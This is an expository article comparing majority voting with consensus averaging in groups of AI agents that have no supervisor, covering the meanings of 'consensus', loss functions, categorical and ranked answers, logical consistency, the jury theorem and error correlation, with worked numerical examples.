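# Majority voting or consensus averaging in groups of AI agents without a supervisor

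## The problem and the two rules

Majority voting and consensus averaging are two ways for a group of software agents to settle on one answer when no agent decides for the rest. An agent here is a program that works out its own answer and exchanges messages with other programs. It may be a forecasting routine, the controller of a small robot or a language model solving a problem. An agent's knowledge state is its current answer, which may be a number, a category or a set of statements. The agents usually start with different knowledge states because they use different data or methods, but the person running the group needs a single answer.

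In a group of AI agents, a supervisor usually collects the others' answers and decides for the group. Without a supervisor, each agent must combine the answers it receives with its own and update its knowledge state, a step that researchers call integration. Under majority voting, an agent adopts the most common answer among those it has gathered, while under consensus averaging it moves to a value in the middle of them. If all goes well, the whole group holds the same answer after enough exchanges.

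### Doing without a supervisor

According to *InconLens* (2026), centralised designs are among the most widely used for groups of language-model agents. An orchestrator (a supervisor that also plans) splits up the request, assigns the parts, monitors progress and decides when to stop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this arrangement for well-defined work by three to five agents. It lists clear control flow and easy debugging as advantages, because a developer can inspect the supervisor's decisions.

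According to the same guide, a supervisor is a single point of failure and a bottleneck in tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes), since everything has to pass through one model. A supervisor can also do harm while it is running. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that the subordinate agents generally cannot see the full task. If the orchestrator divides the work badly or picks the wrong specialist, the mistake affects every agent downstream, and those agents are poorly placed to catch it.

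Laws and Nita-Rotaru (2026) make the case against central control at a larger scale in *PANDA*. Their architecture connects thousands of language-model agents that belong to different owners. At that scale, central registries and planners become bottlenecks, some component is likely to be failing at any time, and there may be no one all the owners trust to vouch for the others. In their tests on a question-answering benchmark, PANDA completed every task under faults that stopped existing systems. In one of its three team patterns, an orchestrator still plans the work for a small team, so the result supports removing the system-wide centre more than removing every local one.

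PANDA also needs a lot of machinery to replace the centre, almost none of which a supervisor with five known workers would need. Each agent keeps its own partial list of other agents and what they can do. News of arrivals and departures spreads by a gossip protocol, in which agents pass it from one to another until the whole group has it. To find crashed agents, each agent periodically sends a test message to another. If it gets no reply, it asks several more agents to try. If they fail too, it declares the silent agent dead after a timeout and announces the removal. An agent wrongly declared dead announces itself again. Newcomers need a signed certificate from an existing member.

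Without a supervisor, a group mostly loses oversight. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) lists explicit data flow, less communication and a coherent overall plan as advantages of central control, and describes it as especially suitable where a human has to follow and correct the work. In a group that only has to settle on an answer, a developer who wants to know why the group answered 18 has no single log to open, and no agent can tell from a handful of messages whether the rest of the group has finished.

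### Five forecasts, three answers

Suppose five agents forecast tomorrow's temperature, in degrees Celsius, as 18, 18, 19, 24 and 26.

A strict majority vote chooses the value held by more than half the agents. That would take three of the five, and no forecast has three, so the strict rule returns nothing. A looser rule chooses the dominant value, which is the most frequent one, whether or not more than half the agents hold it. Here the dominant value is 18. It is also called the mode in statistics and the plurality winner in elections. People who build agent systems usually mean this looser rule when they say "majority voting."

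Consensus averaging replaces the agents' differing values with a central one. This is usually the mean, the sum divided by the number of agents. Here the mean is 105 divided by 5, or 21, which no agent forecast. Sometimes it is the median, the middle value when the forecasts are sorted, which here is 19.

So the same five forecasts give answers three degrees apart, and none of them is a mistake. Each is the best available answer under a different measure of disagreement, as one can check by scoring the three candidates against the five forecasts:

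| Candidate answer | Agents that hold another value | Sum of distances | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (dominant value) | 3 | 15 | 101 |
| 19 (median) | 4 | 14 | 76 |
| 21 (mean) | 5 | 16 | 56 |

The dominant value minimizes the number of agents holding a different value, however far off they are. The median minimizes the total distance in degrees. The mean minimizes the total squared distance, so one forecast eight degrees away counts as much as sixteen forecasts two degrees away. A builder who picks a rule is therefore choosing which of these columns to minimize, even if unintentionally.

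Voting, unlike averaging, also needs a way to break ties. *An Intelligent Social Collective with Facebook-based Communication* (Maleszka, 2021) applies both rules to the same messages. In its model, an agent waits until it has a set number of knowledge states, including its own, before it integrates them. Each state counts as one vote. In one case, an agent rates a statement at 7 and receives the ratings −1, −1, 2, 2, 2 and 7 from others. The vote gives 2 and the average gives about 2.6. In another case, the seven ratings are three of −1, three of 2 and one of 7. The average is about 1.4, but the vote is tied between −1 and 2. The agent picks one of them at random, so two agents with identical messages can form opposite opinions.

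### Three meanings of "consensus"

Much of the difficulty in reading about this subject comes from the word "consensus", which three research communities use for different things.

In consensus theory, a consensus is the value that lies closest overall to a set of conflicting values, given some measure of distance. Zgrzywa introduces the problem in *Consensus Determining with Dependencies of Attributes* with the stock example of weather stations that forecast different temperatures for the same region. Nguyen (2005) gives the definitions in *Processing Inconsistency of Knowledge on Semantic Level*. The agents' opinions on a subject, including repeats, form a conflict profile. A good consensus should represent the members of the profile as well as possible and be the best compromise between them, but in general no single value does both. Minimising the sum of distances favours representation,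 while minimising the sum of squared distances favours compromise and partly achieves representation. For plain numbers, the first method gives the median and the second gives the mean, which are shown in the last two columns of the table.

Nguyen's definitions also cover answers that can't be averaged as numbers. An opinion about the wind, for example, may combine a type (gusty), a direction (north) and a speed. The distance between two such opinions is how much one must be changed, by adding, removing or swapping values, to match the other, averaged over the attributes. Maleszka notes that in practice, applying the theory often requires only a median or an average. The result depends on how distance is defined. If any two different answers count as one unit apart, the value closest to the answers overall is the dominant value, and voting becomes a special case of consensus theory. Maleszka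 also derives the voting strategy from consensus theory. When work in this tradition contrasts "consensus" with "dominant value", the relevant contrast is between averaging and voting.

Engineers of distributed control use "consensus" to mean a common value that all agents approach over time. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, trace the formal study of consensus among experts to statistics and management science in the 1960s, and review the use of consensus in fusing sensor readings and keeping vehicles in formation. Each agent repeatedly shifts its number towards those of its neighbours, the agents it can exchange messages with. *Security Protection in Cooperative Control of Multi-agent Systems* (2021) defines consensus as all the agents' numbers approaching any single value γ, and average consensus as the case where γ is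 the mean of the starting values, (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n. If five forecasters start with a mean of 21 and all end on 26, they have reached consensus but not average consensus.

*A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) applies this sense of consensus to reasoning agents. Each agent has a belief state, written as a list of numbers, and disagreement is the gap between the agents' belief states and their average. The agents communicate until the total gap falls below a set tolerance.

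In debates between language models, "consensus" usually means that discussion stops once a set share of the agents accepts an answer. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, test thresholds of more than 50%, more than 66% and 100%, with agents indicating after each message whether they agree with it. The paper compares this with voting protocols, in which several proposals remain under consideration and the agents vote after the third turn. *L-MAD* (2026), an evaluation of debate in legal reasoning, similarly distinguishes consensus protocols, which make agents negotiate towards one conclusion round by round, from voting protocols, which keep their reasoning separate until a final count.

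An agreement threshold is not a form of averaging, because it does not measure distance or locate a centre. The version that requires more than half is closer to a majority vote than to a mean. If "consensus" beats voting on a test of language models, that result is evidence about negotiation, not about whether those agents should average.

Some authors even use "consensus" to mean voting itself. In *Models of Consensus for Multiple Agent Systems*, O'Leary (1994) uses the word for a majority vote that a central agent counts. For example, three computers solve the same critical problem, and the system adopts any solution that two of them share. O'Leary also cautions that even complete agreement does not guarantee a correct answer, which applies to every sense of "consensus".

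### The rule and the protocol

The rule is the function of the agents' starting answers that the builder wants the group to compute, such as their mean or most common value. The protocol is the set of messages and updates the agents use to try to compute it. *Finding Consensus in Multi-Agent Networks Using Heat Kernel Pagerank* (2015) defines the two separately. It first defines the consensus value as a chosen function of the starting states, then addresses whether a given protocol reaches that value.

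Olfati-Saber and colleagues make the same distinction. In an alignment problem, all agents only have to end up with the same value. In what they call the f-consensus problem, that value must also equal a particular function f of the starting values, such as the mean. A single agent can cause a group to solve the first problem but not the second. Suppose the agent that forecast 26 never changes its number, while the other four keep moving towards the numbers they receive. All five end on 26, which is not the mean of their starting values. If two agents hold different numbers and never change them, the group never agrees.

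Someone who judges such a group by its final answer can easily misidentify what went wrong. The group never calculated the mean, so its answer of 26 is not evidence against the mean as a rule. The five agents' unanimity is not evidence that they calculated it.

### One count or repeated local updating

A group can hold a proper count without a supervisor. Every agent sends its starting answer to every other agent, then applies the rule to the full list. They all get the same result if every message arrives and they break ties the same way. This takes 20 messages for five agents and 249,500 for 500. Laws and Nita-Rotaru consider maintaining reliable connections between every pair of agents intractable at scale.

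Larger groups therefore tend to work by repeated local updating. Each agent updates its estimate using the few answers it has received, passes the new estimate on, and repeats. This need not change the result when the group is averaging. Olfati-Saber and colleagues show that in a connected network with two-way links, the averaging protocol leads every agent to the mean of all the starting values, even if a million agents have only six neighbours each.

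Majority voting has no such guarantee. Take the same five forecasts, and let each agent integrate after gathering three votes. The agent at 19 gathers its own value and those of the agents at 24 and 26. All three differ, and the random tie-break picks 24. The agent at 26 then gathers its own value and the two 24s, and switches to 24. Three of the five agents now hold 24, a strict majority, although only one of them had forecast it. The two agents at 18 will also switch once each gathers two 24s. Every agent has applied the rule correctly to the votes it gathered, but the dominant value of the original five was 18.

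The order of messages can matter even more. *Reaching Consensus via non-Bayesian Asynchronous Learning in Social Networks* (2014) compares two ways for a group to start. If all agents begin by declaring what they know, the group settles at once on the majority opinion. If they begin silent and update one at a time, the whole group copies the first agent to report, which may well be wrong. A single count uses independent answers, but after the first few updates the answers are partly copies of one another, so a large majority may rest on very little information.

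### Where the comparison comes from

The direct comparison of the two rules in unsupervised groups comes mostly from Marcin Maleszka at Wrocław University of Science and Technology, who began with consensus theory. In *Knowledge in Asynchronous Social Group Communication*, Maleszka (2016) argued that a decentralised group could obtain results similar to those of prediction systems that relied on a supervisor to integrate the agents' knowledge. The agents communicated asynchronously, sending messages and integrating knowledge at their own irregular times. Maleszka (2017) combined this with a model of how a group's consensus shifts as new members slowly bring in new opinions. Meanwhile, a prototype weather forecaster in Wrocław had done slightly better with the dominant value than with the consensus-theory methods, although a supervisor made the final choice in that early trial. This small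 difference led Maleszka to use the dominant value in the decentralised groups as well, before any theory predicted which rule should do better. The later papers model human social networks, where voting and averaging are two of several ways for an agent to react to a message. *Social Collective as a Modular Group Modeling Tool* (2025) describes that model in full.

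## First step: identify the kind of answer the group must give

The kind of answer often determines whether a group should vote or average, regardless of how accurate the agents are. To vote, agents only have to recognise when two answers are the same. To take a median, they must also be able to order the answers, and to take a mean, they must be able to add and divide them. Unordered categories therefore allow only a vote, while ordered grades allow a vote or a median. Numbers allow all three, although a vote on numbers needs some preparation. Rankings and sets of linked statements are harder because majority votes on each part can produce an inconsistent whole.

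### What each summary minimises

For the forecasts 18, 18, 19, 24 and 26, the most common value, the median and the mean are each best on a different measure of disagreement. The same is true for any set of numbers.

Under a hit-or-miss penalty, a candidate answer gets one penalty point for each agent that holds a different value. With n agents, its total is n minus the number of agents that hold it, so the most common value has the lowest total.

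Absolute error instead adds up the distances from the candidate to each agent's answer. If the candidate moves up from 18.5 by 0.1, it is 0.1 further from each of the two agents at 18 and 0.1 closer to each of the three agents above, so the total falls by 0.1. The total keeps falling until the candidate reaches 19, the median. Beyond that, it rises, because more agents lie below the candidate than above it. With an even number of agents, every point between the two middle values gives the same lowest total.

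For squared error, write m for the mean of the answers x₁, …, xₙ. The total penalty for a candidate c is then

Σ(xᵢ − c)² = Σ(xᵢ − m)² + n(c − m)²

The first term on the right is the same for every candidate, and the second is zero only when c = m. In the example, the first term is 56. The candidate 18 is three degrees from the mean, so its total is 56 + 5 × 9 = 101.

Some penalties fall in between, such as Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. According to *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021), Australia's Bureau of Meteorology uses it to compare temperature and wind-speed forecasts. If the loss becomes linear at three degrees, the best answer to the five forecasts is about 20.3, between the median and the mean. A forecast's influence on the answer grows with its distance from that answer up to three degrees and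 then stays constant, so the forecasts of 24 and 26 have the same influence.

Consensus theory, which Barthélemy and Janowitz set out formally in 1991, extends this to answers that can't be added up. Nguyen gives two criteria for choosing the group's answer. An O1-consensus minimizes the summed distance to the agents' answers, and an O2-consensus minimizes the summed squared distance. An O2-consensus can be much harder to compute. If an answer has several independent attributes, an agent can find an O1-consensus one attribute at a time, but this doesn't work for an O2-consensus. For many kinds of structured answer, finding an O2-consensus is NP-complete, so there is no known fast general method. Nguyen recommends approximate algorithms for these. Without a supervisor, every agent would have to run one each time it integrates answers.

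Whoever will use the answer should first set the penalty for errors, because the best forecast depends on it. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated a volatile asset price and three forecasters. A statistician knew the process and forecast the true mean each day, an optimist always forecast 5, and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician had by far the lowest squared error, 5.07 against the pessimist's 7.61. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the median minimizes expected absolute error and the median of this skewed price was less than half its mean. A forecaster who had the statistician's knowledge but reported medians had an absolute error of 0.86.

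Gneiting points out that forecasters who are told only to "predict" may report means, medians or something else. Similarly, if one agent's model was fitted to squared error and another's to absolute error, the agents can report different numbers even when they hold the same beliefs about the outcome. The builder should tell every agent which summary to report before choosing how to combine the reports.

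### Categories and grades

Averaging is meaningless when the possible answers are categories with no natural order. If agents code rain as 1, snow as 2 and sunshine as 3, a group split evenly between rain and sunshine will average to snow. The builder has to use a vote instead, and has to make sure that answers with the same meaning are counted as the same answer. Otherwise, two language models that reply "Paris" and "Paris, France" will split the vote.

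Taking the majority answer also means treating all mistakes as equally costly. Suppose five agents inspect a machine part. Four call it sound and one calls it cracked, and passing a cracked part costs nine times as much as scrapping a sound one. If the vote shares are accurate probabilities, passing the part has an expected cost of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, while scrapping it has an expected cost of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The group should therefore scrap the part, despite the four-to-one vote. Gneiting (2017), in *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?*, proved that under any cost structure other than equal costs, the most probable category is sometimes the wrong choice.

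Gneiting advises working with probabilities instead of labels, which changes the group's answer from a category to a number. If an agent sends "20% cracked", the others can average that number with their own, and each agent can account for how bad each kind of error would be just once, at the end. A label doesn't show whether an agent is 51% sure or 99% sure.

Ordered grades, such as low, medium, high and critical, fall between categories and numbers. Suppose five agents rate a software fault low, low, medium, critical and critical. The vote is tied between low and critical, and the median is medium. The mean depends on the numbers assigned to the grades. With 1, 2, 3 and 4, it is 2.4, closest to medium, but with 1, 3, 10 and 30, it is 13, closest to high. The median stays at medium for any numbers that keep the grades in order. *Metric and latticial medians* (Monjardet, Barthélemy and colleagues,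 2009) explains that the median of points on a line depends only on their order, not on the distances between them.

The median of an odd number of grades is also the result of a series of majority votes. Three of the five agents put the fault at medium or above, but only two put it at high or above, so the majority votes yes to "at least medium" and no to "at least high", and the result is medium. Such votes never contradict each other, since an agent that says "at least high" must also say "at least medium". People have also used medians in elections. The survey *Consensus perspectives* describes majority judgement, a voting system tested in 2007 that takes the median of each candidate's grades.

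### Numbers

Agents that compute their answers to several decimal places will almost never agree exactly. Each value then gets one vote, and the winner depends only on the tie-break rule. Before voting on numbers, agents have to round them or sort them into bins, which are ranges whose values all count as the same answer.

Nothing can replace this step, for a formal reason. For discrete values, hit-or-miss scoring picks out the most probable one. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021) proves that no penalty does the same for continuous quantities, even when the distribution has a single smooth peak. If a distribution is almost flat over some interval, with a slight peak at one point, the penalty would have to favour that point. If the peak were elsewhere in the interval, the penalty would have to favour the new point instead. But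 as both peaks shrink, the two distributions approach the same flat one, on which the two points must score equally. Since this holds for every interval, the penalty must be the same for every proposed answer, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

However, binning requires an arbitrary choice. Suppose six agents forecast 18.2, 18.8, 19.4, 21.6, 21.9 and 22.3 degrees, and the builder uses bins two degrees wide.

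| Bin edges | Fullest bin | Forecasts in it | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even degrees | 18 to 20 | 18.2, 18.8, 19.4 | 19 |
| Odd degrees | 21 to 23 | 21.6, 21.9, 22.3 | 22 |

The winner moves by three degrees even though the forecasts and the bin width stay the same. The way a program drops decimals also affects the result. Rounding to the nearest degree gives three votes for 22, while cutting off the decimals gives a tie between 18 and 21. In a group without a supervisor, all the agents must therefore use the same bins, or two of them can count the same messages and adopt different answers.

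Gneiting describes a version of hit-or-miss scoring that avoids fixed edges by counting an answer as a miss only if it is off by more than a set tolerance. The best answer is then the midpoint of the interval, twice as wide as the tolerance, that holds the most probability. For the six forecasts, a tolerance of one degree gives two intervals with three forecasts each. This represents the group more fairly than either row of the table, because the agents are split. With a tolerance of half a degree, the best answer falls in the upper cluster. The builder still has to choose the tolerance, but a user can judge whether it is reasonable, because it is how far off an answer may be and still count as right. For some quantities it makes sense to set the tolerance as a ratio. Gneiting cites a proposal from survival analysis under which a prediction of two months counts as accurate if the patient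 dies after between about one and four months.

A mean needs no bins, but it can be a value that no agent gave. If five agents say 0 and five say 10, the mean is 5. Its total squared error is 250, against 500 for either 0 or 10, so 5 is the best answer by that measure. By absolute error, every value from 0 to 10 scores the same. By hit-or-miss scoring, 5 is the worst of the three because it matches no agent's answer.

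If half the agents answer 0 and half answer 10, whether the mean of 5 is sensible depends on what the number is for. If they are estimating how many tonnes of sand to order, 5 may be a reasonable hedge. If they are robots choosing to pass an obstacle at the 0-metre mark or the 10-metre mark, averaging sends them into the middle of it. The builder should check whether a value between two acceptable answers is also acceptable. Averaging compass bearings as ordinary numbers is a common mistake, because 350° and 10° both point roughly north but their mean is 180°, due south. Averaging the directions as arrows, component by component, avoids this.

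One clear advantage of the mean in a split group is that it moves gradually. If six agents answer 0 and five answer 10, the vote and the median are both 0. If one agent then switches from 0 to 10, both jump to 10, while the mean rises from about 4.5 to 5.5.

Maleszka's seven ratings of −1, −1, 2, 2, 2, 7 and 7 are a milder case, where the choice of rule hardly matters. The vote gives 2 and the average is about 2.6. Even on squared error, the vote does nearly as well, with a total of 68 compared with about 65.7 for the average.

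It matters more in the companion example, where the vote is tied between −1 and 2. The agent may draw −1 even though four of the seven ratings are positive. Because the ratings are ordered, a builder who wants an answer that some agent holds could take the median, which is 2, and avoid the draw.

### Rankings

Suppose each agent ranks several options, such as which of three repairs to do first. The natural way to vote is to compare the options in pairs and see which one most agents prefer in each pair. Monjardet and colleagues give the classic case in which this fails. One agent ranks x above y above z, the second ranks y above z above x, and the third ranks z above x above y. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. These majorities form a cycle, so the group has no first choice.

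Bhattacharya and Gravel (2021) show that, for suitable distances, a majority relation still has the smallest total distance to the agents' preferences of any relation, including those that aren't rankings. In the example, the majority relation disagrees with one agent on each pair, for a total of three disagreements, while any ranking has at least four.

In the late 1950s the mathematician John Kemeny proposed choosing the ranking with the fewest such disagreements. This method always returns a ranking, but in the three-agent example each agent's own ranking has four disagreements, so the three tie. Monjardet and colleagues add that finding Kemeny's ranking is NP-hard in general. With three options an agent can check all six possible rankings, but ten options have more than 3.6 million.

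The counterpart of averaging for rankings is to order the options by their mean position. This is quick and can't produce a cycle, but it can overrule a majority. Suppose three agents rank *a*, *b*, *c* and two rank *b*, *c*, *a*. Then *a* beats each of the others by three votes to two and comes first in Kemeny's ranking. Averaging puts *b* first, with a mean position of 1.6 against 1.8 for *a*, because it takes account of how far down the other two agents rank *a*.

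### Linked statements

Many knowledge states have several parts. If the parts are independent, the agents can combine each one with a method suited to its type. *Knowledge Conflicts Resolving in the Multi-Agent Decision Support System Using Multi-Stage Consensus* (Sobieska-Karpińska and Hernes, 2012) does this for business decisions. Each agent sorts elements such as suppliers or products into those it believes present, those it believes absent and those it doesn't know about, and also gives an expected rate of return and a date. An element goes into one of the three sets only if more than half the agents put it there. For the numbers, the method takes a middle value under the first criterion and a mean under the second. If five agents split two, two and one over an element, it goes into no set, so the combined decision may have gaps that no agent's decision had.

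When the parts of an answer depend on each other, majority voting can produce a contradiction, which is worse than a missing part. Suppose three agents monitor a water pipe and all accept that water flows if and only if the valve is open and the pump is on.

| | Valve is open | Pump is on | Water flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
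| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent gives consistent answers, but majority voting produces an inconsistent set, in which the valve is open, the pump is on and no water flows. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem isn't limited to majority voting. For statements linked like these, no rule can guarantee a complete and consistent result if it treats all agents alike and decides every statement in the same way, using only the answers to that statement.

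Groups that exchange information piecemeal are especially vulnerable to this problem. In Maleszka's model, each message carries a single statement with its rating, and the agent integrates one statement at a time. An agent that worked this way on the pipe would adopt all three majority answers and pass them on without comparing them.

One remedy is to vote only on the valve and the pump and infer the flow from those results, which gives the answer that water flows. Another is to vote only on the flow, which gives the opposite answer. The builder has to decide in advance which statements are evidence and which are conclusions. If the agents have inspected the valve and the pump, the first remedy makes better use of what they know. It also gives the group a reason for its answer, whereas a vote on the flow alone doesn't show what is wrong with the pipe.

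Belief merging, a branch of logic-based AI, instead searches for the consistent description closest to what the agents believe. Konieczny and Pino Pérez distinguished two families of methods. Majority operators favour the description with the smallest total distance from the agents' beliefs, while arbitration operators try to avoid descriptions too far from any one agent's beliefs. For logical knowledge, these roughly correspond to voting and averaging.

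*On consensus in belief merging* has an example with three people and a Paris railway station, the Gare St Lazare. Alice believes the station is neither south nor east of the centre. Bob believes it is south of the centre and more than half an hour from the airport. Charlie believes it is not south and that the trip takes less than half an hour. The distance between a description and a person's beliefs is the number of statements one would have to flip before that person could accept it. Two descriptions tie for the least total distance:

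| Description | Alice | Bob | Charlie | Total | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not south, not east, long trip | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Not south, not east, short trip | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A majority operator that adds up the distances allows both the short trip and the long one, so its result is only that the station is neither south nor east. The paper does not count this result as a consensus because it contradicts Bob. An arbitration operator that compares the trips by the largest distance from any person, then by the next largest, picks the long trip, because the short one is two statements away from Bob's view.

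If a second person with Charlie's beliefs joins, the totals become three for the long trip and two for the short one, and the majority operator switches to the short trip. The arbitration operator stays with the long trip however many more people with those beliefs join, since each of them is only one statement away from it. A mean would eventually shift towards them as their number grew, so arbitration is closer to taking the midpoint between the two most extreme answers. It suits a group in which many agents may be copies of one another.

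## Second step: predict accuracy from the agents' errors

When the answers can be either voted on or averaged, the better rule depends on the agents' errors, especially on whether those errors are correlated. The simplest case is a single vote or average taken before any discussion. The agents have not yet influenced one another's answers, so a few formulas can predict the group's accuracy fairly well.

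### The jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet calculated how often a majority of jurors would be right. The result, known as the jury theorem, covers questions with two possible answers. Suppose that each of n agents is right with probability p, that n is odd, and that one agent's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is then right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

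where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k agents out of n. With five agents at p = 0.6, the chance that exactly three are right is 0.346. For four it is 0.259 and for five 0.078, so the majority is right with probability 0.683.

| Accuracy of each agent | 5 agents | 11 agents | 25 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |

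As the group grows, its accuracy rises towards 1 if each agent's accuracy is above one half and falls towards 0 if it is below. If each agent's accuracy is 0.4, for example, the group does worse than any of its members.

An overall accuracy of 0.6 isn't enough to put a group in the middle row. Suppose each agent is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, for an average of 0.6. A majority of 25 will get nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the hard ones wrong, so its accuracy will be about 0.51 instead of 0.85. The agents' errors have to be independent over the whole set of questions, and they aren't if some questions are harder for every agent.

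With more than two possible answers, agents can be right less than half the time and the group can still be accurate. List and Goodin showed in 2001 that each agent only has to be more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one, because the wrong votes are split among several answers.

*Noise and Fluctuations Can Undermine the Efficiency of Majority Rule* (Vilone, 2022) simulated groups choosing among five possible answers, modelled on volunteers who grade the damage in disaster photographs. Each group contained only one kind of agent. Experts were right with probability 0.95, volunteers with probability 0.5 and inexperienced agents with probability 0.2, which is no better than chance. A group adopted its most common grade and broke ties at random. Each group occasionally compared its score with another group's and switched to that group's kind of agent if the other had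 scored higher.

In groups of five, experts drove out everyone else. When Vilone kept the agents the same and let the rules compete, majority rule beat letting a random member decide, both for experts and for volunteers. The two rules did equally well for inexperienced agents. In groups of 35, however, volunteers survived and made up about 47% of the final population of 500 groups, which Vilone attributes to noise.

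However, the noise comes from how the simulation scores groups, not from the voting. Groups faced an average of one task between comparisons, so some expert groups had faced none and scored zero. When Vilone raised the average to five tasks and then ten, the volunteers' share fell to about 27% and 14%. The model's probabilities also explain why this happened only in large groups. Five volunteers choose the right grade about 71% of the time, but 35 do so more than 99% of the time, so little except luck separates them from experts. The simulation is therefore a good reason not to choose between teams based on a few test questions, but it provides little evidence against majority voting.

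A majority vote can also be less accurate than the group's best member. In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, Shapley and Grofman consider five independent voters, two of them right 90% of the time and three right 60% of the time. Either strong voter alone scores 0.900, but the majority scores only 0.877 because the three weaker voters can outvote the other two. If each strong voter's vote counts three times as much as a weak one's, the group scores 0.927. With these weights, the weak voters affect the result only when the strong voters disagree.

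When agents vote independently on a question with two possible answers, the best weight for each agent's vote is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability of being right. The weight is about 2.2 for an agent that is right 90% of the time and 0.4 for one that is right 60% of the time. It is zero at 50% and negative below that, because reversing the answer of an agent that is usually wrong gives useful evidence. Without a supervisor, every agent needs the same list of weights, and someone has to estimate them from past questions.

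### The error of an average

For averages, the quantity to predict is the size of the error. Suppose that each agent's error averages zero over many questions, with variance σ², and that any two agents' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of n estimates consists of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

σ²(1/n + ρ(n − 1)/n)

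As n grows, the first term vanishes and the second approaches ρσ². Adding agents cannot reduce the variance below ρσ². The table gives the typical error of the mean forecast, in degrees, when individual forecasts are typically off by two degrees.

| Number of agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 1.15 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.10 |

If the errors are independent, going from five agents to 25 cuts the error by more than half. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, adding those 20 agents reduces it by less than a fifth of a degree. One forecaster that uses different data would probably be a better use of the money.

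The formula leaves out bias, an error that stays the same from question to question. If every forecaster predicts two degrees too high, the mean is two degrees too high for any n, and so are the median and the dominant value. In general, the mean's expected squared error is its variance plus the square of the average bias. Bias is easy to remove once someone has compared enough forecasts with outcomes, because every agent can subtract the same two degrees. Subtracting a fixed amount doesn't remove a shared error that changes from day to day, such as one caused by a bad satellite reading.

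### Which rule suits which errors

If the errors are small, symmetric and roughly bell-shaped, the mean is the best of the three summaries. The median is less precise because it ignores how far each answer lies from the middle. For independent, normally distributed errors, the median's variance is about 1.4 times the mean's in a group of five and about 1.57 times in a large group. The dominant value is even less accurate for fine-grained numbers, because the counts depend largely on where the bins fall.

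Gross errors reverse the order. Suppose four thermometers read 19.5, 20, 20 and 20.5 degrees and a fifth reads 95. The mean is 35, while the median and the dominant value are both 20. Such errors matter even when they are rare. If forecasts are typically off by one degree, but one in ten comes from a distribution ten times as wide, the mean of 25 forecasts is typically off by about 0.66 degrees and the median by about 0.28.

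The most common value resists outliers only when they are scattered. If three of seven sensors lose their connection and report 0, while the other four report 19.8, 20.1, 20.4 and 20.9, the most common reading is 0, but the median is 19.8. In a single count, the median can withstand any errors in fewer than half the agents, although an agent that stays faulty through repeated exchanges can do more damage.

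Researchers in pattern recognition have compared the two rules for classifiers that estimate a probability for each category. Under the Sum rule, the group adds up the probabilities, which is equivalent to averaging them, and picks the category with the highest total. Under the Vote rule, each classifier votes for the category it rates most probable, and the group picks the category with the most votes. Experiments had sometimes favoured one rule and sometimes the other. To explain this, Kittler and Alkoot (2003), in *Sum versus vote fusion in multiple classifier systems*, analysed a case with two categories, equally good classifiers and independent errors in the estimated probabilities. They proved that Sum always beats Vote if those errors are Gaussian. In simulations with heavy-tailed errors, where very large mistakes are more common, Vote could beat Sum.

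Suppose, in the same kind of model, that the true probability of the right category is 0.6 and that each of five classifiers estimates it with an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation 0.2. One classifier picks the wrong category 31% of the time. Voting reduces this to about 17% and averaging to about 13%. Heavy-tailed errors favour voting, because one very wrong estimate can change the average a lot but counts as only one vote. For example, four estimates of 0.6 and one of 0.05 average 0.49, which gives the wrong category, while the vote is four to one for the right one.

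Graded confidence has a similar advantage in the models in *Information-sharing and aggregation models for interacting minds* (Migdał, Raczaszek-Leonardi and colleagues, 2011), where observers must say which of two stimuli is stronger. An observer's skill is the slope of the curve that relates the stimulus difference to the observer's choices, so a steeper curve means finer discrimination. If n equally skilled observers pool their confidence, the group's slope is √n times one member's. If they only vote, it is about 0.8√n times one member's, so eleven voters discriminate about as well as seven observers who share their confidence.

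That is a small loss when confidence reports are hard to obtain or unreliable. The same models also give a rule of thumb for following the best member instead of the vote, which applies when that member's slope is more than 0.8√n times the group average. In a group of 25, the best member's slope would have to be about four times the average.

*Investigating The Fusion of Classifiers Designed Under Different Bayes Errors*, a follow-up by Alkoot and Kittler, also found that voting does worse when agents are unequal. They combined two classifiers at a time, either equally strong (with true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.7 for the right category, say) or unequal (0.6 and 0.8, or 0.5 and 0.9). Vote did worse with the unequal pairs, and the gap was wider when the errors were uniformly distributed than when they were Gaussian. Sum did about equally well with all the pairs. This supports averaging less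 than it seems to, because each comparison kept the pair's average probability fixed, and Sum uses only that average. Pairs are also an awkward test of voting, because every disagreement between two voters is a tie.

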